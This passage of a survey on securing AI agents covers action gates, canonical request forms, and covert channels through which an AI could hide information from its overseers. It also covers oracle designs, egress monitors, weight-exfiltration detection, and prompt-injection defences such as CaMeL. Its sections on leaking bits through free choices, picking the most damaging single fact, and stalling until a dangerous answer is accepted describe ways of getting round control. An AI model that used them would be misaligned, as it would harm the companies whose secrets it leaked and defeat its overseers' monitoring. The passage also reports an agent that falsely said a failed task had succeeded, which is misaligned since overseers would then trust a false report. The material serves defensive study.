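The tool may do something other than the action that was checked if it interprets the agent's original text by its own rules. In a hypothetical case from Thaler, a company and its service provider disagree about whether one part of a web address matters, so an employee gains access to a colleague's account even though both programs work as their designers intended. Thaler recommends that all parties use the same canonicalisation, but it is simpler to give the tool only the canonical form.

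Timing flaws are harder to fix. Suppose the agent may spend €10,000 a day and has spent €6,000 when it requests two payments of €3,000 each. The gate checks both before either appears in the accounts. Each payment alone would bring the total to €9,000, so the gate permits both, and the agent's total reaches €12,000. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Faramesh narrows the gap between approval and execution with a signed permit. The tool must refuse any action without one, and each permit is valid only for a particular hash, policy version and state. A permit can also expire, and a retry after a failure needs a new decision. Fatmi concedes that closing the gap entirely would require locking everything the decision depends on. The company can lock its own budget by reserving the money when it approves the action, but it cannot lock a supplier's website.

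Agents also create such gaps in their own plans, for example by looking up a balance in one step and spending it in a later one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes several remedies, including a tool that fuses the two steps into one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that on a benchmark of 66 tasks the combined remedies cut the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent. Fusing removes the delay between the two calls, but only if the risky pair has been recognised, and *Mind the Gap* uses a language model to do that. The review also reports that later work found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change after an agent plans an action and before it acts.

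### Three emails with one hash

Fatmi illustrates canonicalisation with an agent that wants to send an email with the subject "hi" and the body "ok". The agent might write the request in three ways:

- The plain version gives the tool, recipient, subject and body in that order.
- The reordered version has the same fields in a different order.
- The padded version has a space after "ok" and an extra field called "meta", which contains only an empty value.

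Faramesh turns all versions of the action into the same text and therefore the same hash. In the example, the policy would defer the email whichever version the agent wrote.

Reordering the fields is safe because the requests are in JSON, a common text format in which the order of named fields has no meaning. Dropping the space and the empty field depends on a judgement about what the email tool does with them. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out a more cautious method. It sorts the field names and removes spaces between the elements of the request, but leaves text values unchanged and keeps empty values. Under this scheme, the padded version would have its own hash.

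A general rule that removes spaces and empty fields is unsafe because they sometimes change what a tool does. A space after "ok" in an email doesn't matter, but one in a password or file name can, and in some text formats two spaces at the end of a line create a line break. Many programs that update records leave a value unchanged if its field is missing but delete the value if the field is present and empty. The designer therefore has to decide for each field of each tool, and should remove a space or empty field only if the tool behaves the same way without it.

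A mistake in canonicalisation does less damage if the tool executes the canonical form. The recipient then gets "ok" without the space, which may not be quite what the agent asked for, but the gate has judged everything that was sent. If the tool instead checks the hash and then sends the original, everything that canonicalisation removed goes out unexamined. This might be a stray space, which could carry at most a little hidden information, or an ignored field, which might contain a second recipient. Fatmi's description is compatible with either design, so anyone who builds such a gate has to choose between them. In one passage the gate forwards the canonical action to the tool, and in another it does not carry the contents of requests at all.

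Merging can also suppress actions that the company wants. Faramesh executes each hash only once unless the policy allows repeats. This protects against double payment, but it would also block the second of two deliberate payments of the same monthly fee. Including the invoice number in the canonical action gives each payment its own hash.

A program can also read two different numbers as the same one. Rundgren and colleagues use a standard number format that cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992. If a program reads account numbers as ordinary numbers, it will read 9,007,199,254,740,993 as 9,007,199,254,740,992, which may be a different account. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such long numbers as text, which avoids the problem.

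To treat synonyms as equivalent, a system needs a list that someone has to maintain. Faramesh can treat "prod" and "production" as the same destination for new software only because a list of aliases equates them, and that list is part of the trusted base. Fatmi requires requests with the same meaning to have the same canonical form, but also states that canonicalisation enforces "syntactic and structural equivalence, not semantic truth". These statements are compatible only if "the same meaning" means equivalent under the designer's rules and alias list.

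### How well Faramesh did in its developer's tests

Faramesh's developer tested a prototype on a single Apple M1 computer, with artificial requests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per decision | 2.24 milliseconds at the median, 9.61 at the 95th percentile |
| 10,000 versions of the same request | One hash |
| 200 timeouts and emergency stops | All denied or deferred |
| 1,000,000 copies of one request, from 64 parallel processes | No double execution |
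| Attempts to act without a valid permit | None of 10,000 succeeded for each of three methods |
| Attempts to act under an outdated policy | None of 50,000 succeeded |
| Coverage, the share of execution attempts that did not run without a valid permit | 99.93 per cent |

The speed is the most convincing result. A language model often takes seconds to write a request, so a few extra milliseconds will rarely matter, even if a busy company server is several times slower.

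The test with 10,000 versions is weaker evidence. It covers only the variations that the developer's program generated, and a real agent may produce others. It also detects only splitting, so a useless canonicalisation that turned every request into the same text would pass.

The coverage figure is the most troubling. Complete mediation requires 100 per cent. As Fatmi defines coverage, 99.93 per cent means that 7 in 10,000 attempts led to an execution without a valid permit. At that rate, a company that makes 50,000 payments a year would make 35 of them without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose. That may be right, but a gate should stop those too, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the bypass tests, in which no attempt succeeded.

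### A finite vocabulary of actions

Faramesh accepts requests in many styles and translates them. It is also possible to give the agent a short menu and accept nothing else. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose this under the name Finite Action Calculus. It has four parts: a finite set 𝒜 of action types, a type system 𝒯 that fixes what kind of value each parameter can take, a set of policy conditions, and an authorisation function

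σ : 𝒜 × 𝒯 × Context → {allow, deny}

where the context includes the user's identity and the limits of the session. The model proposes an action from the menu. A policy checker that contains no language model evaluates σ. If the answer is "allow", a trusted program called an adapter turns the action into a real tool call. The model itself never writes a call to a sensitive tool.

Their example is a research assistant whose actions include retrieving, reading and summarising documents, saving a note to memory and sending an email. For the invoice agent, three actions might be enough: pay an invoice, ask the supplier a question about it, or pass it to an employee. If "pay" takes only an invoice number from the company's own register, the adapter can fill in the account and the amount, much as in Lampson's purchase-order scheme. The agent then cannot write a wrong account number, and there are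 no variant spellings of accounts to reconcile. It can still choose the wrong invoice. Only the types of action are finite, because a question to a supplier can contain any text.

Bhattarai and Vu call their gate the Command Gate and state a theorem about it. If σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of outputs from the model can bring about an action that is not in 𝒜 or one for which σ returns "deny". "Correctly implemented" covers a good deal here:

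- σ is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer.
- The gate has complete mediation.
- No language model takes part in the decision.

The adapters must also translate each action faithfully, and the context must be accurate. Bhattarai and Vu therefore include the adapters in the trusted base, along with the parser, the policy engine, the component that labels and tracks sensitive data, and the audit log.

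If every action needs permission and the gate never permits a forbidden one, no forbidden action happens. This conclusion follows almost immediately because the assumptions are so strong. The theorem is still useful because, like Moon and Varshney's, it requires no assumptions about the model's intelligence or motives, so an engineer can check its assumptions without understanding the model.

The theorem covers only authorisation. Bhattarai and Vu point out that an agent permitted to send emails can still send a harmful one. They also acknowledge that good policies are hard to write, and recommend starting with strict ones.

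To the objection that a fixed menu is too restrictive, Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful deployment limits the agent somehow, and that a menu makes the limits explicit. The deployer can add any legitimate action to it except "unbounded, free-form execution". This answer works well for paying invoices, where a few actions cover nearly all the work, but much less well for a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. A menu with the entry "run this program" would satisfy the definition, but the entry would give the gate almost no information about what the program would do.

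Whether such a menu leaves agents enough freedom has to be measured. Bhattarai and Vu propose four criteria: no forbidden actions in tests with planted instructions, fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions blocked, less than a 10 per cent drop in the agent's success rate, and a median decision time below 50 milliseconds. They report no results of their own. Faramesh's prototype would easily meet the speed target, but Fatmi did not measure how well agents work with the gate in place.

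### Why programs have no computable standard form

Structured requests are easy to canonicalise because people designed the format and can list how equivalent requests may differ. In JSON, the differences are mainly in the order of the fields, the spaces between elements, and the notation for numbers and special characters. Rundgren and colleagues give a rule for each and forbid duplicate field names, which programs might interpret differently. A computer can apply the rules in a single pass, sorting the fields as it goes.

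Graphs are harder to put in a standard form, but it is possible in principle. A computer can number the points of a graph in every possible order, write down the connections each time, and keep the description that comes first alphabetically. Two graphs with the same structure always get the same description. With 10 points there are 3,628,800 orders to try, and with 20 there are more than two quintillion, so mathematicians look for faster methods.

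No algorithm can compute a canonical form for every program, however long it runs. Two programs are equivalent if they always do the same thing. A canonical form c does exist: c(p) can be the shortest program equivalent to p, or the alphabetically first if there are several. *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited* (2009) treats canonical forms as a way to solve equivalence problems. An algorithm that computed c for all programs could decide whether any two programs p and q are equivalent by comparing c(p) with c(q). It could then also decide whether a program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

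Much of the trouble with denylists arises because a coding agent's commands are small programs. As Chen and Lin point out, a denylist matches what a command looks like, but the command's effect is determined only when it runs. Translating commands into a standard notation would catch some variants, but no translation can give the same form to all commands that have the same effect.

The gate can avoid the problem by judging a program's effects instead of its text. A coding agent can run any program inside a sandbox, as long as the only way out is through the gate. A payment has to leave the sandbox as a request with an account and an amount, however convoluted the program is, and the gate can convert that request to the standard form. This approach fails when the outside effect is itself a program, for example when the agent publishes software for other people to install. The gate can then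 check who is publishing, where and under what name, but not everything the software will do.

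## Can a standard form stop an AI hiding information in its output?

A gate that executes only canonical forms makes rules enforceable and removes choices in which an agent could hide information. Lampson's service could leak information through its bill because it could choose the amount. An agent has the same freedom wherever more than one version of its output would be accepted.

### How much a free choice can carry

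If an agent can choose among N outputs and its owner would accept any of them, the choice can carry up to

log₂ N bits

to someone who sees the output and has agreed a code with the agent. This is the channel capacity of the choice. With only one acceptable output, N is 1 and the capacity is zero.

For example, a payment request with eight named fields can list them in 8! = 40,320 orders. The bank treats all these orders alike, so the AI can hide about 15.3 bits (log₂ 40,320) of information in its choice of order. Once the gate sorts the fields into a fixed order, their order can't carry any information.

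Suppose ten invoices are due this week and the company doesn't mind whether the agent pays each one on Tuesday or Thursday. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible payment schedules, so the agent's choice can carry ten bits to anyone who sees the bank statement. Sorting the fields doesn't prevent this, because it only removes the choice between different ways of writing the same action, and the schedules are different actions that the company likes equally well.

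If one request contains both the eight fields and the week's schedule, the agent has 40,320 × 1,024 = 41,287,680 possible outputs, so its choice of output can carry 25.3 bits. Canonicalisation removes 15.3 bits and leaves ten.

The company could remove those ten as well by always paying on Tuesday. A tie-breaking rule like this works when ordinary software can compute the answer, but not when the company has no way to find a good answer without the AI.

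### Davidad's sequence of remedies

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, has suggested a sequence of remedies for such cases, from the easiest case to the hardest:

1. *Require a unique answer.* The AI must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer would be. The total of a list of invoices is an example.
2. *Normalise symmetries.* If the correct answers differ only in something irrelevant, such as their order, software converts the answer to a canonical form.
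3. *Hide the solution.* Some solutions are too hard to normalise. Programs, for instance, have no computable canonical form. The box then keeps the solution, and users can only send it queries, such as a request for the next action. They must prove that every equivalent solution would give the same reply.
4. *Bound the number of different answers.* Most real problems have many correct solutions that behave differently. If someone can prove that there are at most N kinds of behaviour, the AI's choice carries at most log₂ N bits.
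5. *Regularise the randomness.* If N is too large, the AI must choose almost at random among the correct behaviours, using random numbers from a certified source.

Hiding the solution works only if the box also replies after a fixed delay, because two equivalent programs can take different times to run.

For the last remedy, let Q be a fair lottery over all correct behaviours and P the probabilities with which the AI really chooses. The relative entropy

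D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

measures in bits how far the AI departs from the lottery. With the 1,024 payment schedules, an AI that draws fairly from a favoured half of them departs by one bit. An AI that always picks the same schedule departs by ten. If the departure stays below ε bits whatever secret the AI holds, the output reveals less than ε bits about the secret on average.

Dalrymple had not worked out the details, and expected computing time to grow as the permitted leak shrinks. If one bit per sentence remained, 1,000 sentences could carry 1,000 hidden bits, which is too little to steal a gigabyte of data but more than enough for a password.

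### Is two bits a day little enough?

Dalrymple suggested that perhaps two bits a day would be an acceptable capacity for hidden messages. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take 128 days to leak, and a one-terabyte AI model would take about 11 billion years. If a company changed its keys every 90 days, at most 180 bits of a key could leak before it expired.

Dalrymple's limit is very strict by older standards. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, a threshold 43,200 times Dalrymple's limit. At one bit per second, the 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes. The guideline classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.

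The invoice agent would have trouble meeting the limit of two bits a day. A company that pays 50,000 invoices a year pays about 200 each working day, and if the agent may pay each one today or tomorrow, its choices can carry 200 bits a day. Even the two-bit limit protects some secrets poorly. A supplier's price in whole euros below €1,024 takes only ten bits, so the agent could leak it in five days.

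### Checking a language model's random choices

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a list of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce many different ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an intruder who has taken over the server that runs a model could use this freedom to smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that define it, inside ordinary answers. The amount of hidden information cannot exceed the entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

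The proposed defence removes most of that unpredictability. The operator records a seed, a number that fixes all of the model's random draws, and a trusted server uses it to recompute a random sample of the answers. Rounding differences between chips occasionally cause mismatches without any tampering, so the intruder can hide information only among those. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

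Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, added a monitor that accumulates evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs. It still failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 answers. They conclude that such low rates could sufficiently slow the theft of a whole model but "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets". At 0.03 bits per token, the 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

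Replay has a larger gap as a containment method. Rinberg and colleagues point out that it offers no defence against a model that leaks as part of its intended behaviour. A trusted copy of that model would produce the same leak from the same seed, so the two answers would match.

### Oracles with few answers or no motive

If the model itself may be hiding information, its owner can restrict the answers it can give. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle for which at least one possible answer would lead to its release. Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* can only choose from a short list of answers that its keepers consider safe, which in the simplest case are yes and no. A choice from 32 answers carries at most five bits.

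Answers that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose the keepers trust any five-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together the Oracles could send a dangerous ten-bit message that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rorke would allow this only if the keepers can verify the first half, reward the Oracle and shut it down before asking for the rest. They also want each Oracle to maximise only the reward for its current answer, because otherwise a single Oracle could build up the message over several questions.

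A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If the Oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and make the prediction true. The *counterfactual Oracle* addresses this problem. It can write as much as it likes, but it has no motive to influence its readers. Normally, the system shuts the Oracle down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody gets to read the answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what really happened. The reward is

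R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the answer stays unread and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Only unread answers earn anything, so the best strategy is to predict what F will be if nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. Sometimes the owner wants a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask about future risks hope to prove the prediction wrong. In Holtman's variant, the unread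 answers occur only in the world model the Oracle uses for planning.

The short list limits each answer whatever the Oracle's goals are, while the counterfactual design works only if the Oracle pursues the reward, which depends on its training. The counterfactual design also needs questions that an automatic system can score.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A list of approved answers is little use to someone who wants a new design or program. Simon Fischer, in *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), suggests shrinking the set of possible answers at random instead. Let S be the set of answers that would do the job and D the dangerous ones among them, which an untrustworthy AI might prefer because they serve some other goal. The owner chooses a random function that gives every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only answers numbered 0. Each answer has a 1 in m chance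 of being acceptable, so

P(any dangerous answer remains) ≤ |D| / m

expected number of useful answers left = |S| / m

If there are 10¹² useful answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and m is 10⁹, the chance that any dangerous answer remains is at most one in a million. About 1,000 useful answers remain, so the AI's choice among them can carry about ten bits instead of 40. Unlike canonicalisation, this method does not require anyone to know which answers are equivalent.

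The mathematics is sound, but it requires dangerous answers to be rare, and nobody can count them. Fischer expects them to be rare because an answer that secretly serves another goal has to be highly optimised for it. In the discussion under *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern objected that many ordinary plans are dangerous because of what they leave out. A plan for medical research might neglect to secure a database, and the AI itself could then leak. Gwern added that even one bit of choice could do damage if it decided between a secure database and an insecure one. Another commenter replied that the AI cannot choose which bit it controls. If two answers remain, it can only choose between two randomly selected, complete plans.

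The AI can also decline to answer. Its owner may then assume that m was too high and lower m, so a deceptive AI could keep declining until a dangerous answer becomes acceptable. Fischer suggests comparing the behaviour of several different AIs to protect against this. He regards the scheme as a last resort and would prefer that nobody build such an AI.

### A monitor for outgoing messages

An agent that writes messages all day needs a more practical defence. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a monitor that every outgoing text must pass through. Its stages run in a fixed order:

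- A canonicaliser removes characters that readers cannot see and puts structured data into a standard order. It comes first so that the later stages examine standard text.
- Detectors look for passwords and other confidential data, and estimate how much hidden information the message could contain.
- Rewriting stages replace optional wording with a standard version, or have a language model rephrase the whole message.
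- Timing stages control when messages leave and how many can go out.

Any stage can pass the message on, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. The monitor also keeps a capacity ledger, which gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. Each suspicious message uses up some of the allowance, and when it runs out the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. A company could use such a ledger to enforce a limit like Dalrymple's if the detectors' estimates are good enough.

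To find out what still gets through, Metere wrote 15 test programs that hide random bits in text, images or sound, along with receivers that try to recover them. If X is the hidden bit and Y the recovered one, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

This is one bit if Y always reveals X, and zero if the receiver can do no better than guess. With every stage active, the capacity fell to zero for 14 of the 15 programs. The exception hid information in the average brightness of images. Making all images equally bright would ruin them, so the monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which still allows log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image.

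The default settings are weaker. They make only changes that cannot damage a legitimate message, and they reduce the capacity of the text channels by 60.2 per cent on average. Four of these channels kept their full capacity, although the monitor flagged every attempt to use them.

A measured capacity of zero is also a weaker result than the upper limit of log₂ N, which applies to any code an agent could invent. Metere's measurements show only that particular programs failed, and a better one might succeed. The monitor's developer also wrote the tests, which leave out the stage in which a language model rephrases messages. If that model is unavailable, the message goes out without rephrasing, whereas a cautious action gate would refuse it.

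Rewriting also cannot remove the agent's choice of what to say. Metere acknowledges that at least one bit always remains, because the agent can choose whether to send a message. The company could get a firmer limit by having the agent choose from approved templates for its letters to suppliers. A choice among 16 templates carries at most four bits per letter, as long as ordinary software fills in the details.

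### When one bit does the damage

Christian Schroeder de Witt objects in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting the number of bits leaked does not necessarily limit the harm. The company might have two secrets, a list of 1,000 supplier prices at ten bits each and the fact that it will be unable to pay its bills next month. At two bits a day, the price list would take 5,000 days to leak, or nearly 14 years. The news about the bills is only one bit, a yes or no, and would take half a day.

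Unlike an ordinary program, which has no reason to leak the most damaging fact rather than some random part of the data, an intelligent agent can work out which fact would do the most harm. An intelligent receiver may expect a message about that fact. If it does, both already know what the message is about, and the agent has to send only the answer.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

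- The sender is not strategic, so it does not select what to leak by the damage it would do.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

Ordinary limits often meet the condition on entropy when the harm is spread over a lot of data, as with the price list or a model's weights. The condition is very hard to meet for a single fact. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. If outsiders put the chance that the company will run out of money at 1 in 100, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The agent can convey more than that by choosing whether to send a message.

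The argument is theoretical, and some of the evidence Schroeder de Witt cites on whether AI agents can coordinate in this way is preliminary. But a company can sort its secrets by how much harm leaking a single bit of each could do without waiting for better evidence. The safest course is to keep the most dangerous secrets from the agent entirely.

### Keeping information out of the box

Keeping information from a program is also easier than preventing leaks from it, as Dalrymple argues in *Side-channels*. A running computer gives off traces of its work through timing, sound and magnetic fields, and an outside observer can use any instrument to detect them, while the program inside has no instruments. If the computer correctly evaluates a deterministic function, the result depends only on the inputs, so no other information about the outside world can reach the program.

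This requires a sandbox with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or source of randomness. The inputs must also be free of unwanted information. For example, an AI that learns the board game Go by playing against itself gets no facts about human psychology.

Commenters objected that, on real computers, rounding errors can reveal something about the processor and hardware faults could let in outside signals. Dalrymple replied that memory faults occur between 0.2 and 20 times per billion device-hours, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took perhaps one to three million device-hours. At the highest of these figures, the whole training run would average 0.06 faults. A run 100 times as long might have six, but random faults carry hardly any useful information. Parallel processing is a greater difficulty, because the order in which processors finish can affect the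 result. Dalrymple thinks engineers can prevent this, but only with deliberate effort.

The company cannot withhold that much information from the invoice agent, which runs on a general-purpose language model and has to read its email, but it can limit what the agent sees for each task. If the company starts a fresh copy for every supplier and provides only that supplier's records, a letter cannot reveal what a competitor charges, however the agent words it.

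## What does grounding in evidence and trusted data guarantee?

Even an agent that sees only one supplier's records has to read that supplier's emails, and anybody can send an email. The agent might repeat a false statement from an email, or send money to an account number that a fraudster put in it. Grounding addresses both problems by requiring that a claim, or a value used in an action, be traceable to evidence or a trusted origin.

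A claim needs support from an identified document or record, whereas a value used in an action needs to come from a source that is entitled to supply it. *AIRGuard* sums up the difference as "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." For example, an email that gives a new bank account for a supplier is good evidence that somebody sent the company this account number, but it does not authorise a payment to the account.

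### Checking claims against their sources

Grounded answering usually has four steps:

1. *Retrieve.* Software searches a chosen collection of documents for passages about the question, and the model answers from those passages instead of from memory.
2. *Split.* A program, usually another language model, breaks the draft answer into separate claims.
3. *Check.* A checker compares each claim with the passage it rests on and decides whether the passage supports it.
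4. *Withhold.* The system removes any claim that fails, or passes it to a person.

Suppose the invoice agent drafts a letter to a supplier that says: "We paid invoice INV-0042 on 3 March and deducted €200 for damaged goods." The bank's records can support the payment and its date, and the warehouse's delivery report can support the deduction. If the bank has no record of the payment, the letter does not go out.

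Agents make errors that such a check would catch. *AIRGuard* describes a test run in which an agent ran a packaging program, received an error message and then reported that the packaging had succeeded.

Each step can go wrong. The search may miss the document that matters. Splitting the text can change its meaning, for example by turning "we have paid everything except the freight" into "we have paid everything". An answer can also mislead even when every claim in it passes the check. For example, a letter might list two paid invoices but leave out a third that the company has refused to pay.

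Even if all four steps work, a claim supported by the records can still be false. The warehouse may have miscounted the damaged goods. A fraudster may have emailed a fake confirmation of a price rise, which then supports the agent's statement about the new price. Or the records may include a payment sent on Monday but not its return by the bank on Wednesday. The company can reduce these risks by deciding which records count as evidence for which claims. If only the bank's records count as evidence of a payment, no email can support the claim that one was sent. The company still depends on the bank's records being correct and up to date.

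When evidence is missing, the right answer is to say so, but an automatic checker may not reward that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks on which a language model judges the answers. It found that 29 of the 141 tasks could not be completed as written, for instance because the database had no data for the requested dates. It excluded them, partly because the judge might prefer an answer that tried something else.

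### What a checker's errors add up to

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 40 are unsupported. The checker catches 90 per cent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 48 |
| Let through | 4 | 912 |
| Total | 40 | 960 |

Among the claims that pass the checker, the unsupported share falls from 4 per cent to about 0.4 per cent (4 in 916). But the checker also flags 48 supported claims, so more than half of the 84 flagged claims an employee reviews are false alarms. That proportion rises as the agent improves. If only 4 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag about 4 unsupported claims and 50 supported ones, and the employee might soon stop looking closely.

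A letter contains several claims, so an error is more likely per letter than per claim. If the errors are independent, a letter with ten claims has a 34 per cent chance of containing an unsupported one before the check and 4 per cent afterwards. However, a letter with ten supported claims has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false flag. The company can make the checker less strict, but then more unsupported claims will get through.

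As with the trial invoices, these rates don't hold against an attacker, who looks for claims that the checker gets wrong. Willison (2025) makes this point about AI filters in general in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in application security. If the checker is a language model, text planted in the evidence it reads may also influence its verdict.

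The company can check some claims without a model. Ordinary software can compare an invoice number, a date or an amount with the matching field in the bank's record, and it doesn't make the statistical errors that a model-based checker can. It makes sense to use software for every claim that has such a field and the model-based checker for the rest, such as the reason for a deduction.

### Instructions planted in data

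A fraudster may be able to attack the invoice agent just by sending an invoice with a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the email as one continuous text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the data, rather than by building better filters for suspicious text. The database then never reads the data as a command. The same fix doesn't work inside a language model, because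 ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information.

Bhattarai and Vu express the limit as a theorem, though they only sketch the proof. If a system decides what counts as a command only from the text itself, an attacker can write text that passes for a command with a probability above zero. That probability may be tiny, so training may still be useful, but training alone can't provide a guarantee. A guarantee requires a trusted program outside the model to record where each piece of text came from, in a form that the text's author cannot forge.

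Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Newer models resist familiar attacks better. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made 949 attacks on each of several undefended models, none succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. They warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity.

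Resistance also depends on where the planted text is. *Trident* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks on AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark for this problem. On ReplanInject, a new benchmark where the planted text is inside the document the agent has to act on, 12.9 per cent of attacks on the same undefended model succeeded. The invoice agent is in this position whenever it opens an invoice.

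### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system called CaMeL that leaves the model as it is and controls what untrusted text can reach. Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to check the invoice that Norwell Paper, a supplier, sent for purchase order 7781, and to pay it if the amount agrees with the order. CaMeL would work as follows:

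1. *Plan.* A language model called the planner sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the amount, look up the order and Norwell's account in the company's records, and pay if the amounts agree.
2. *Read.* When the program needs the amount, another language model reads the invoice. This reader has no tools and must return a value of the requested type, in this case a number.
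3. *Label.* The interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan, labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. *Check.* Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user.

The check is an action gate that examines each value and its origin. Planted text can cause the component that reads it to return a wrong number, but it cannot add a step to the plan, because the planner never receives that text.

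The separation of planner and reader comes from a design Willison published in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can tamper with the notes can make the reader return a different address. The plan is still what the user wanted, but the document goes to the wrong person. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the notes, so its policy can refuse to send the document there.

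*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that would suit the invoice agent: never send money if the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. In the Norwell example, the account comes from the supplier list and the amount from the purchase order, so the payment can go ahead. If the plan took the account number from the invoice instead, the gate would block the payment even if the number were correct.

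When a supplier emails to say it has changed banks, an employee has to confirm the new account, for example by calling a phone number already on file, and then update the supplier list. The employee trusts that phone number because it comes from the list, and treats the email only as a reason to call.

### How labels spread

Tracking where data comes from and where it may go is called information-flow control. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, a value z computed from x and y gets the label

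label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted. For secrets, each value has a set R of permitted readers, and only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Suppose the agent drafts a letter to Norwell from two files, Norwell's order and a competitor's price list. Only the company and Norwell may read the order, and only the company and the competitor may read the price list. Only someone allowed to read both files may read the letter, which leaves just the company, so the gate blocks the letter to Norwell however the agent has worded it. The rule is cautious, since it blocks the letter even if the prices had no effect on it.

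*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies such labels to messages, tool arguments and results. FIDES runs an agent's tool call only if its labels satisfy the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference for a small programming language that can express a planner like CaMeL's. Noninterference means, roughly, that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change anything labelled trusted. In the paper's example, an injected instruction can't alter the subject or text of a message, but an address that the reader extracted from an email remains untrusted.

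Labels only become more restrictive as a computation goes on. If the planner reads a single untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards depends on that email and is untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. CaMeL avoids this by keeping untrusted text from the planner. FIDES lets its planner either work with hidden values or open one, which restricts its later actions.

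### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

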